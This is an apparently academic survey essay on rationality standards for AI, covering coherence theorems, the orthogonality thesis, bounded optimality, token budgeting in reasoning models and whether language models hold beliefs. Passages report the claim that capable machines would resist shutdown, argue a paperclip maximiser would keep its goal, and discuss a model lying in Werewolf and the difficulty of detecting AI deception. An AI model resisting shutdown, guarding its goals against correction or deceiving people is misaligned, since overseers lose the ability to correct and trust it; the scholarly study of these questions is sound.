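Writers on AI safety have used such arguments to predict that sufficiently capable machines will maximise expected utility. They claim that an agent that does not is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none, and that sufficiently capable machines will avoid this. Many of these writers add that such machines would probably acquire resources and resist being shut down.

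Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that any theorem supports the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of credences that rules out no circumstance, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point.

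### Must preferences be complete?

A woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as it would with one of two identical pots of money. If the dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. She still has to pick something when offered the choice, but she can do so without preferring it.

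Call the egg with a dollar A+, the egg alone A, and the album B. She prefers A+ to A and cannot rank B against either. If she starts with A+, she may exchange it for B, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B. She may then exchange B for A, since she doesn't prefer B to A, which leaves her with the egg she started with but without the dollar.

Unlike the cyclic trader, she could have refused these exchanges without going against her preferences. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already passed up. Having given up A+, she refuses A and keeps the album (B). This policy never forces her to act against her preferences, provided she can foresee her choices and her strict preferences are transitive. Refusing A would go against them only if she preferred A to B. In that case, since she prefers A+ to A, she would also prefer A+ to B and would not have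 given up A+ for B.

The policy does make her choices depend on her history. Suppose two people with the same preferences can each choose the album or the plain egg, and one of them once gave up the egg with the dollar. She has to refuse the plain egg, while the other may take it, though both stand to gain the same things. After the first exchange she behaves as if she preferred the album to the plain egg, so the policy partly closes the gap in her preferences that it was meant to protect. It also requires her to remember what she passed up, and a language model that starts each conversation afresh may not be able to.

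Ryan Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* challenges the proviso about transitivity. Doody defends the principle that an agent should not disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. He argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate transitivity. If he is right, Thornley must either reject the principle or find another proof that the policy is harmless.

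Other defenders of coherence arguments think that Thornley's standard for what counts as a "theorem" is too strict. In the discussion of his essay, one critic gave a short theorem about an agent that puts a price on every swap between possible worlds. If this agent cannot lose money through any series of swaps that returns it to its starting world, and it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand money to move from world 3 back to world 1. Some defenders go further and combine a money pump for transitivity with the Complete Class Theorem. Thornley replies that these pumps rule out only cycles of strict preference, and that transitivity requires more. A person may be indifferent between coffee with no sugar and coffee with one grain, between one grain and two, and so on up to a thousand, yet prefer no sugar to a thousand grains. These preferences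 are not transitive, even though they contain no cycle of strict preference.

The critic's theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap. The critic acknowledged this but replied that nobody should expect a plain-English description of a theorem to list all its assumptions. By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error. They also agreed that coherence alone cannot establish that AI is dangerous. That conclusion requires a separate argument that the machines will have goals at all.

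### Will capable machines avoid exploitation?

Even if violating any of the axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, a capable machine might tolerate being open to exploitation. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that full protection would probably not be worth the resources it required. A flaw in an agent's preferences does harm only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and is in a position to do so. A swindler can still lie to or threaten a perfectly coherent agent. Maximising expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world also takes more computation than any machine can perform.

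Organisations can succeed despite having cyclic preferences. Suppose a board of three decides by majority vote. Alice ranks the options Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies with such boards survive in competitive markets, perhaps because nobody gets the chance to exploit the cycle.

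Bales also points out that no one has found a money pump for continuity. An agent who violates that axiom might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, even one in a billion. That may be a poor bargain, but it is not the certain loss that a money pump produces.

He also objects that it may be empty to predict that future machines will maximise expected utility. Someone who pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple seems to be the victim of a money pump, but she may simply want a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. If outcomes are described this finely, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Andrews's tests avoid this problem because the tester fixes the goods, prices and budgets in advance, so a customer can fail them. The prediction about machines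 is informative only if it comes with similar limits on what they might value.

Bales therefore makes the weaker claim that training and competition will push machines towards coherence, most strongly in situations that they often meet and in which others could exploit them. The arguments on both sides support roughly this claim. They suggest that a machine is unlikely to last if anyone can exploit its cyclic preferences, but they don't show that a capable machine must have a preference between every pair of options.

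### Can a goal be irrational?

Coherence places almost no limits on what an agent wants. Andrews warns that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory with terrible credences and terrible goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

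Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His thesis is about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers who infer from it a claim about what is likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, in which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both in theory and as physical systems.

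Some philosophers hold that certain goals are irrational in themselves. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin asks, "Desires can be crazy, but can they be irrational?" He means basic desires, which do not derive from other desires. A thirsty man's desire to turn on the tap is irrational if he knows that the water is off, but his desire for a drink is basic and cannot be irrational in that way.

Derek Parfit's best-known candidate for an irrational desire is Future-Tuesday Indifference. A man with this indifference cares about pleasure and pain in the normal way, including on Tuesdays while they last, but never about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false belief about Tuesdays, and his indifference is simply a fact about him. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) attributes the fault to arbitrariness,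 since he treats like cases differently for no reason. Parfit's Within-a-Mile Altruist, who cares about other people's welfare only if they are less than a mile away, has the same fault.

The first man seems vulnerable to a money pump. On Monday he pays a dollar to move an operation from Wednesday, when it would hurt slightly, to Tuesday, when it will be agonising. At midnight he starts to care about Tuesday's pain, so he pays another dollar to move it back. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Sharon Street's observation that, on this reading, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. But the pump exploits the change in his preferences at midnight, not the arbitrariness that Parfit objected to. A man who never cared about pain on any Tuesday, even while feeling it, would have no reason to move the operation back, and his preferences could satisfy every axiom.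 If he is irrational, he has a substantive failing that no test of coherence will detect.

Bostrom does not need to decide whether Parfit is right. The man could be excellent at planning, and Bostrom's thesis concerns that skill, not rationality in the fuller sense. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the familiar argument for AI risk then uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. This premise requires general intelligence that surpasses people's in nearly every respect, and people can reflect on their goals and change them. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. If the two premises concern different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

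Müller and Cannon illustrate the charge with a superhuman machine for playing Go. The risk argument requires the machine to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, which means reasoning about far more than the game. They ask why a machine that can do this could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, as an adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is not to beat the child soundly.

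Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can consider whether it ought to protect ecosystems instead, but it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the one it has is how many paperclips would result. Changing goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It might switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused and promised a mountain of them if it agreed, but even then it would be switching in order to serve its old goal.

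Häggström grants that the Go machine could consider any thought that people can. But greater intelligence does not make an agent more likely to accept a falsehood, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", then nothing matters more than winning, and a clever machine will see that.

This reply assumes that what matters is relative to the agent's goal, which Parfit denied. Häggström acknowledges the gap and leaves open whether there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone wants. If there are, Müller and Cannon's argument still requires that a machine that discovers them would act on them. They think a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, but that anyone who relies on this possibility must argue for it. Bostrom answers that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral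 facts or be moved by them. The risk argument requires only that such a machine could exist, so Müller and Cannon would have to show that any machine that plans that well also has this faculty. Their comparison with people does not show this, because a machine need not acquire both abilities together as people did.

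## What is rational for a machine with limited time and memory?

Expected utility theory defines the best act but doesn't account for the computation needed to find it. A chess computer could in principle follow every line of play to the end of the game before choosing a move, but it would run out of time before making its first move. Just as no finite reasoner can be logically omniscient, no real machine can always calculate the best act in time. In the 1980s, some AI researchers therefore began to look for a standard that a real machine could meet.

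### Russell's four notions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes four notions of a rational agent, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose a machine has two methods for a task. An exact method takes 60 seconds to find an answer worth 100 points, and a rule of thumb takes 1 second to find one worth 80 points. Any answer loses a point for each second the machine takes.

At every moment, a perfectly rational agent performs the act with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. It would give the 100-point answer immediately, which no machine can do because finding that answer takes a minute.

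A calculatively rational agent eventually makes the choice that would have been best when it started to deliberate. It uses the exact method, and its answer is worth only 100 − 60 = 40 points by the time it finishes. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), observe that a chess program of this kind will find the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Much early AI research still aimed for calculative rationality. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought researchers should first write programs that could solve problems in principle and make them practical later. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such programs are a poor starting point for fast ones. They add that the theory was so remote from practice that engineers often ignored it and worked by trial and error.

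A metalevel rational agent chooses the best combination of computation and act for each decision, taking into account the time and other resources the computation uses. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. Such an agent would choose the rule of thumb, which yields 80 − 1 = 79 points. But comparing the two methods also takes computation. If the comparison takes 5 seconds, the total falls to 74, and in harder cases deciding what to compute can take longer than solving the problem.

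A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that performs best among all those its hardware can run. If the machine only faces this task, that program applies the rule of thumb at once and scores 79 points. It doesn't have to compare the methods, because its designer has already done so. If the machine faces many different tasks, the best program may well include some reasoning about which method to use, but only as much as improves its overall performance after accounting for the time the reasoning takes.

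### Choosing a program instead of an act

Bounded optimality depends on separating an agent's behaviour from the program that produces it on a particular machine. The agent function describes the behaviour by assigning an act to every possible history of inputs. The act may be to do nothing while the machine is still computing.

Many agent functions are computable but not feasible, meaning that some program eventually gives the right output but none gives it on time. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that searches every line to the end. It picks the best move in each position, but its agent function is bad because the program is still calculating when it runs out of time and loses.

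A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions, feasible or not. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program:

l_opt = argmax over *l* in L_M of V(*l*, M, E)

M is the machine, L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and *l* is one of those programs. E is the set of environments in which the machine may have to work, each with a probability. V is the value of running *l* on M in those environments, and "argmax" picks out the program for which V is highest. To calculate V, one takes the history of events that the program would bring about in each environment *e*, finds its utility U, and averages:

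V(*l*, M, E) = Σ p(*e*) × U(history that *l* brings about on M in *e*)

Some program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

Russell and Subramanian prove which program is best for simple machines that choose among ready-made methods. If time has a constant cost of *c* points per second, the machine should use the method with the highest *q* − *ct*, where *q* is the quality of its answer and *t* is its running time. In the example, the exact method is better if 100 − 60*c* is more than 80 − *c*, which is true when *c* is below about 0.34. If time has no cost until a known deadline, the machine should use the method with the highest *q* that finishes in time.

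When the deadline is unpredictable, using both methods can be best. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next two minutes, and the machine must then submit its best answer so far. If it runs the rule of thumb first and the exact method second, it will earn about 89 points on average. The rule of thumb alone would earn about 79, and the exact method alone would earn 50, because half the time it would have nothing to submit. Russell and Subramanian apply the same reasoning to a mail-sorting machine that must route each letter before the next one arrives.

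### Satisficing, ecological rationality and resource rationality

Herbert Simon had raised the same problem in economics in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced that term in a campaign to replace the all-calculating "economic man" with an agent whose behaviour is "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that real organisms have. His best-known proposal is satisficing, setting a level that counts as good enough and taking the first option that reaches it. A woman selling her house might accept the first offer of at least £300,000. She may miss a higher one, but she doesn't have to estimate how likely every possible later offer is.

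Under Simon's bounded rationality, an agent needs only to find an acceptable answer, whereas bounded optimality requires it to run the best program its hardware allows. The two are easy to confuse, and *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) lists bounded rationality as one of Russell's four definitions of rationality, in place of metalevel rationality.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed Simon's idea into the theory of ecological rationality. They hold that rules of thumb work well when they suit the environment. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger. The guess is usually right because people talk more about large cities, but the rule fails for a small town famous for a disaster.

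In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply bounded optimality to people and call it resource rationality. They work out which mental strategy would perform best given the brain's limits and the time available, and treat the result as a hypothesis about how people think.

These theories explain apparent errors such as anchoring in different ways. People who have just considered whether a river is longer than 500 kilometres tend to give lower estimates of its length than people who have considered whether it is longer than 5,000. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed biases like this to fast but fallible rules of thumb. A satisficer might start from the number in the question and stop at the first estimate that seems plausible. A defender of ecological rationality might say that numbers in everyday questions are often useful hints, so relying on them is a good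 habit that misleads people in the unusual setting of the experiment.

On a resource-rational account, each adjustment away from the starting number takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before. The rational strategy is therefore to stop adjusting early, even though this biases the estimate towards the starting number. The account also predicts that the bias will shrink when accuracy is rewarded more and grow when time is short.

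### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

The main objection to such explanations is that a theorist can make any behaviour optimal by choosing the penalties afterwards to fit it. A machine that uses the rule of thumb is optimal if the penalty for time is 1 point per second, but at 0.3 points per second a machine that uses the exact method is optimal, with 82 points against 79.7. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The Normativity of Rationality*, similarly complain that psychologists can always propose a new rule of thumb when the existing ones don't explain some behaviour, so there may be no evidence that would refute the theory.

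The reply is that researchers must specify the costs before they derive the best strategy. Lieder and Griffiths hold a person's limits fixed during the derivation, and psychologists can measure many of those limits separately. The theory's predictions can therefore turn out to be wrong, and Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people to be perfectly resource-rational.

Even when nobody can measure what time is worth to an agent, a single value has to fit all of its choices. Suppose an agent spends an extra 59 seconds to gain 20 points. That makes sense only if a second is worth less than about 0.34 points to it. If it then refuses to spend 10 seconds to gain another 20 points, a second must be worth more than 2 points. No constant value fits both choices, much as no utility function fits the customer whose purchases of coffee and cake contradicted each other. A theorist could still suppose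 that the value rose between the two choices, perhaps because the agent was a person who got tired, but would then need independent evidence of tiredness.

### Limits that money can remove

The objection is easier to answer for machines, because engineers can measure a program's running time, its memory and the price of its electricity. But a machine's limits are also much easier to change than those set by human anatomy and metabolism, because its owner can buy a faster machine.

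On a machine three times as fast, the exact method takes 20 seconds and earns 80 points, while the rule of thumb earns about 79.7. The exact method is now the best choice, though it was a bad choice on the old machine and neither program has changed. Anyone who calls a program rational in this sense therefore has to name the machine. The owner must also decide whether one more point is worth the price of the hardware.

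Russell and Subramanian offer a looser standard that depends less on the hardware. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some number *k* such that, on a machine *k* times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program *l*′ does on the original machine:

V(*l*, *k*M, E) ≥ V(*l*′, M, E) for every *l*′

The exact method passes with *k* = 3, because it scores 80 points on the faster machine and the best program scores 79 on the slower one. Russell and Subramanian describe such a program as basically along the right lines. They would not be satisfied if *k* were enormous, as it would be for a chess program that takes 10^50 times too long.

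We usually judge whether a person's choices are rational by what she wants. In Russell and Subramanian's formula, however, U is the designer's goal, and the machine need not represent it at all. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use this difference to explain why language models can look irrational, for instance on tests that psychologists devised for human biases. In their view, the testers are using a measure other than the goals the models were trained for, and the models are not failing at those goals.

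When a model trained to predict text repeats a popular misconception that a human writer would have repeated, it does well at prediction but badly if the measure is truth. Bounded optimality does not determine which measure to use, because its definition takes U as given. Having been trained to predict text is a weaker excuse for a model that engineers have since fine-tuned to give true answers, because the goal of its training is then close to the tester's.

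### Does AI borrow its standard from human behaviour?

Besold and Uckelman argue that people choose the measure of a machine's rationality and base it on themselves. Humans are the only creatures commonly acknowledged to be rational, and users find a machine easier to understand and trust if it reasons in a familiar way. But experiments since the 1960s have shown that people often break the rules of logic and probability, so a machine that never broke them would not reason like a person. It might seem eerie to users, as some almost-human robots do, and it would probably fail the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Besold and Uckelman conclude that we want a rational machine to reason "as we do rather than as we ought", which would make a description of how people reason the standard for machines.

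This argument suits AI research that tries to build humanlike machines. Besold and Uckelman exempt pocket calculators, because people who use them care only about getting the right result. That exemption now covers much more than calculators. For example, Lean's check of OpenAI's proof established the Unique Games Conjecture before any human understood the argument. We can also want to understand a machine without wanting it to share our mistakes, just as a doctor can explain a diagnosis clearly without reasoning badly about probabilities. The formula for bounded optimality does not refer to people either, although a designer may choose a U that rewards answers users can follow.

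Besold and Uckelman also object that if rationality were defined as maximising utility, nobody could act rationally but unethically. That follows only if utility measures moral good. In Russell and Subramanian's formula, utility can measure anything, including the number of letters sorted.

### How long should a language model think?

A model that writes a chain of thought has to stop at some point and answer. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) gives a simple version of the rule that a rational agent would follow, based on earlier work by Russell and Eric Wefald. The value of one more unit of thinking is:

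mVOC(s_t) = E[V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) | s_t] − κ

Here s_t is the agent's state after *t* units of thinking, and V(s_t) is the expected utility of stopping there and giving the best answer available. E[…] is the average improvement the agent can expect from one more unit, and κ is the utility it loses by spending that unit. The agent should continue while the result is positive. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points and the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If another thousand tokens would raise the chance to 73 per cent, they are worth writing as long as writing them loses the agent less than 3 points. The rule looks only one step ahead, so it can stop too early when several steps are useful together but not separately.

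Wang compared human and model attempts at visual puzzles that are solved by inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. Models tended to reason at greater length on puzzles that took people longer. But on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26 per cent longer than their successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the 26 per cent figure compares different models. The models' failed reasoning also contained more words such as "wait" and "actually". On problems about relations between things, however, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately.

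A long failed attempt can still be rational, because an agent has to decide whether to continue before it knows how the attempt will end. A policy that produces some long failures may solve more problems overall. Wang proposes randomly varying a model's token budget on the same problem. If accuracy stops rising as the reasoning gets longer, the extra thinking is wasted. Even then, the model might be pursuing a different goal effectively, if its training rewarded features of long answers as well as correct ones.

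*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) measures waste by dividing the number of the step where the correct answer first appears by the total number of steps. If the answer appears at step 4 of 10, the ratio is 0.4. Every model tested wrote a significant number of ineffective steps in over half of the samples, and stronger models did little better. This measure probably overstates the waste, because a model that has just reached the correct answer may not yet have enough evidence that it is correct, and checking it can be worth the extra steps.

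An exam with a fixed budget gives clearer evidence, because the goal and the limit are both explicit. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each exam listed the points for every question and set one token budget for all the questions together. A good strategy is to start with the questions that offer the most points per token, but the models mostly worked through the questions in order. In the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the tokens a model used on it was −0.48, so later questions tended to get fewer tokens. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens used on it was only 0.11. In one set of ten-question exams, the models used 32 per cent of their tokens on questions that they had failed even when allowed up to 40,960 tokens for each one.

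Question order mattered most when the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points. Two DeepSeek-V4 models still largely followed the order of the page, and they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the same questions ran from easy to hard. Instructions to plan the budget raised the share of questions that the five smaller models seriously attempted in the long exams from 40 to 54 per cent, but did not make the models favour questions with more points.

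Fan and colleagues also tried giving each question its own prompt and an equal share of the tokens. This raised all seven models' scores on 20-question exams, by 5 points on average, but lowered the average score on five-question exams by 2.6 points. Separate prompts also prevent the questions from interfering with one another, so better budgeting may not explain the whole gain. Whatever the explanation, the models that took the long exam whole were not boundedly optimal. They were not running the best program available, because the same hardware could have run a simple program that split up the exam and scored higher.

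Other researchers have built programs that make these decisions more carefully. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) trains language-model agents to judge when planning is worth the computation. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a small separate network to set how much computation each question gets, using features of the question that take little computation to extract, while keeping the average within a fixed limit.

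*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) adds an explicit step of metalevel reasoning, in which an agent decides what work is worth doing next. In tests with three frontier models on four benchmarks, agents with this step did better than those without it in every matched comparison at the main budgets, so the step's benefits outweighed the resources it used. Agents with the step often kept improving at budgets where the others had levelled off. They also used more of their budgets, which suggests that the other agents had sometimes stopped too soon.

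## Do standards of rationality apply to language models at all?

Bounded optimality applies to any program whose performance can be scored, including one that sorts mail, but structural rationality applies only to something that has beliefs, intentions or preferences. If a language model has none of these, it is arational, and contradictory answers from it are a fault in a product.

In *Are language models rational?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists distinguish three questions: whether a model has beliefs, whether those beliefs ought to cohere, and whether they do. They concentrate on the first two and conclude that some language models are arational, while others ought to have coherent beliefs, just as people ought to.

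### What makes a state a belief

Hofweber and colleagues think a quick argument that language models have beliefs is too simple. The argument is that models reliably answer that Paris is the capital of France, so they know it, and nobody can know something without believing it. They object that people can learn from things that know nothing, such as tracks in the snow, which carry information about which animals have passed.

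They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world. There is some evidence for this. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that when researchers altered the activity to flip a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the network was using this information and not merely storing it.

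But one can represent something without believing it. A woman who imagines that she is the head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if she isn't. If she believes it, the fact that it is false is enough to make her belief defective, even if the extra confidence helps her in the kitchen. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, and a state with some other standard is not a belief.

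Pre-training sets a different standard, under which an internal state succeeds if it helps to predict text. Accurate representations will often help, but a simpler, false one would be no worse if it predicted the text equally well. Suppose that everyone whose games the Othello network learned from had misunderstood the same rule. A network that represented the board as those players imagined it would predict their moves perfectly, so it would have no fault by the standard of its training. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only ordinary pre-training has no beliefs, however detailed its picture of the world.

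This reasoning may also imply that human beliefs don't have truth as their standard. Natural selection shaped human brains by their effects on survival and reproduction. True beliefs usually helped, but a false belief that helped equally would have spread equally well. If human beliefs can still have truth as their standard, it is unclear why a model's states could not have acquired that standard while learning to predict. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related point about representation. Predicting the next word of a physics textbook is easier for a system that represents some physics, so training for prediction can select states because they track the world. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that tracking the world is then only a means to prediction. They would need to explain why it isn't likewise only a means to survival and reproduction in people, and they acknowledge that it is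 unclear what gives a state truth as its standard.

### How training can introduce truth

ChatGPT users talk to a model that has been fine-tuned after pre-training. In one common method of fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and engineers train a second network to predict the ratings and then adjust the model so that its answers score highly. The raters reward answers for being true, though they may also reward them for being concise or elegant. Fine-tuning in this way gives the states that produce the answers a new function, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that the change can turn those states into beliefs.

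They describe two other routes. Engineers can connect a model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of the camera, or pre-train it on text selected for being true. Text that was true by accident would not be enough, because what matters is what the states are supposed to do.

That last condition implies that if two teams trained identical networks on identical text, but only one team chose the text for its truth, only that team's model would have beliefs. Yet the two models would give the same answers and have the same internal activity. Anyone who agrees with Broome that rationality depends only on what is in the mind will find it hard to accept that one of these models could be irrational while the other was arational.

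The appeal to human raters has a gap too, since raters reward what they believe to be true. If a rater thinks that bats are blind, she will mark down a correct answer about bats, and the model's states may acquire the function of agreeing with raters. Hofweber and colleagues raise this worry and compare it with an old one, that people see only how things appear. A schoolchild whose teacher marks her work is in much the same position as the model, and nobody infers that she has no beliefs. Unlike a model that learns only from ratings, however, she can also observe bats for herself. The worry is weakest where engineers reward a model for passing a mechanical check, such as the verification of a proof in Lean, because the result does not depend on anybody's opinion.

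If truth is a standard for a model's beliefs, coherence is too, because at least one of two contradictory beliefs must be false and therefore defective. This argument does not apply to a model that only predicts text, because text on the internet contains contradictions and a model that has learned it well will reproduce them. Such a model can still be coherent about its own subject matter, which is text. It is consistent to say that some pages affirm a claim and others deny it, and the model's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1. Its answers conflict only if someone reads them as opinions about the claim.

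### A measure of credence

Coherence of credences is harder to apply, because a model's probabilities attach to tokens and credences attach to propositions. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model a question and looking at how likely it is to agree. Let *p* be the proposition that Sydney is older than Melbourne. The simplest measure would be the probability of "yes" after "Is it the case that *p*?", but a model can also agree by writing "indeed" or "sure". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, which gives as(*p*), and of all those that dissent, which gives ds(*p*). The model's credence is the share of assent in the total:

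cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can assent only by saying "yes" and dissent only by saying "no". When asked whether Sydney is older than Melbourne, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.06. The other 0.40 goes to replies that do neither, such as refusals to answer. The model's credence that Sydney is older is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which is 0.54/0.60 = 0.9. Using 0.54 as the credence would count the probability of a refusal as doubt that Sydney is older.

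Asked next whether Sydney is *not* older than Melbourne, the model assigns probability 0.12 to "yes" and 0.48 to "no", so its credence that Sydney is not older is 0.12/0.60 = 0.2. This credence and its 0.9 credence that Sydney is older are incoherent because they add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

The definition deliberately allows for this failure. If dissenting from a proposition automatically counted as assenting to its negation, the two credences would add up to 1 by definition, and no test could detect the failure. Hofweber and colleagues exclude phrases such as "I am certain that *p*" from the count for a similar reason. A rational speaker says she is certain only when her credence is high, and nobody could check whether a model does the same if the phrase itself counted towards its credence.

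### The accuracy argument

A Dutch book would show that a model with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 can lose money, but most models do not bet. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that assumes only that truth is the aim. Credences should then be close to 1 for true propositions and close to 0 for false ones. The Brier score measures how far a set of credences falls short of this by squaring the distance between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, and adding up the results.

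If Sydney is older, the model's score is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.05. If Sydney is not older, the score is (0 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.45. Lower scores are better. Subtracting 0.05 from both credences makes them add up to 1.

| Credence in *p* and in not-*p* | Error if *p* is true | Error if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 |

The new credences are more accurate whichever city is older, so the model could improve its accuracy without learning any history. A graph with the credence in *p* on one axis and the credence in not-*p* on the other shows why. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0), the ideal if *p* is true, to (0, 1), the ideal if it is false. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings the model closer to both ends. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences there is a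 coherent set that is more accurate in every possible circumstance, whereas coherent credences do not generally have this defect.

The result depends on squaring the distances. If one adds them without squaring, both rows of the table have an error of 0.3 if *p* is true and 1.7 if it is false, so coherence does not reduce the error. People usually defend squaring by arguing that the simple sum rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks *p* is 70 per cent likely would minimise her expected error by claiming to be certain of it, whereas with squared distances she would do so by answering 0.7.

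Hofweber and colleagues hold that the argument applies to a model trained for truthfulness just as it does to a person. The argument gives a model that has only been pre-trained no reason to change its answers, because changing them to lower its Brier score on claims about cities might make it worse at predicting what people write about cities.

### Do the answers reveal what the model believes?

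The argument works only if cr(*p*) measures strength of belief, and ordinary training can make the two differ. Suppose the evidence makes *p* 60 per cent likely, and trainers give a model one point for each correct answer. A model that says "yes" 60 per cent of the time will average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, while one that always says "yes" will average 0.6. Training for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, and the formula would give a credence near 1 for a claim that deserves 0.6.

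Millière and Buckner describe a general form of this difficulty, which Keeling and Street call the bridging problem: nobody has shown how to infer a model's credence in a claim from the probability it assigns to the words expressing it. Keeling and Street also see problems with other ways of measuring credence. A model asked to state its confidence may give a different number each time, and how often it gives the same answer depends partly on how much randomness the user has allowed.

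The measure fails when a model lies. In the party game Werewolf, one player is secretly the werewolf and the others try to work out who it is. A model playing the werewolf will deny being the werewolf when asked. The formula would then assign the model a low credence that it is the werewolf, even while it plans to eliminate its accusers. Hofweber and colleagues accept this limit, saying that their measure covers only "revealed belief". They doubt whether anyone can make sense of what a model believes apart from the text it produces.

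If a language model has beliefs, the place to look for them is inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein propose (as reported by Millière and Buckner) that an internal state counts as belief-like if it tracks the truth, is consistent with other such states, can be read by the same method across different subjects, and guides what the model writes. Current methods do not meet this standard. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained to separate true statements from false ones on the negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. They had probably learned to detect something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia.

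Even a good probe might not show whether the werewolf is lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" is neither lying nor mistaken about his ancestry, and the same may be true of a model playing a part.

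### Irrational, or faithful to its training?

Hofweber and colleagues see one more obstacle to calling a particular model irrational. Suppose engineers pre-train a model on text that contradicts itself, then fine-tune it for truthfulness. If the model then contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may have succeeded in learning its training text. Hofweber and colleagues think the model is still required both to be coherent and to match that text, so its answers alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

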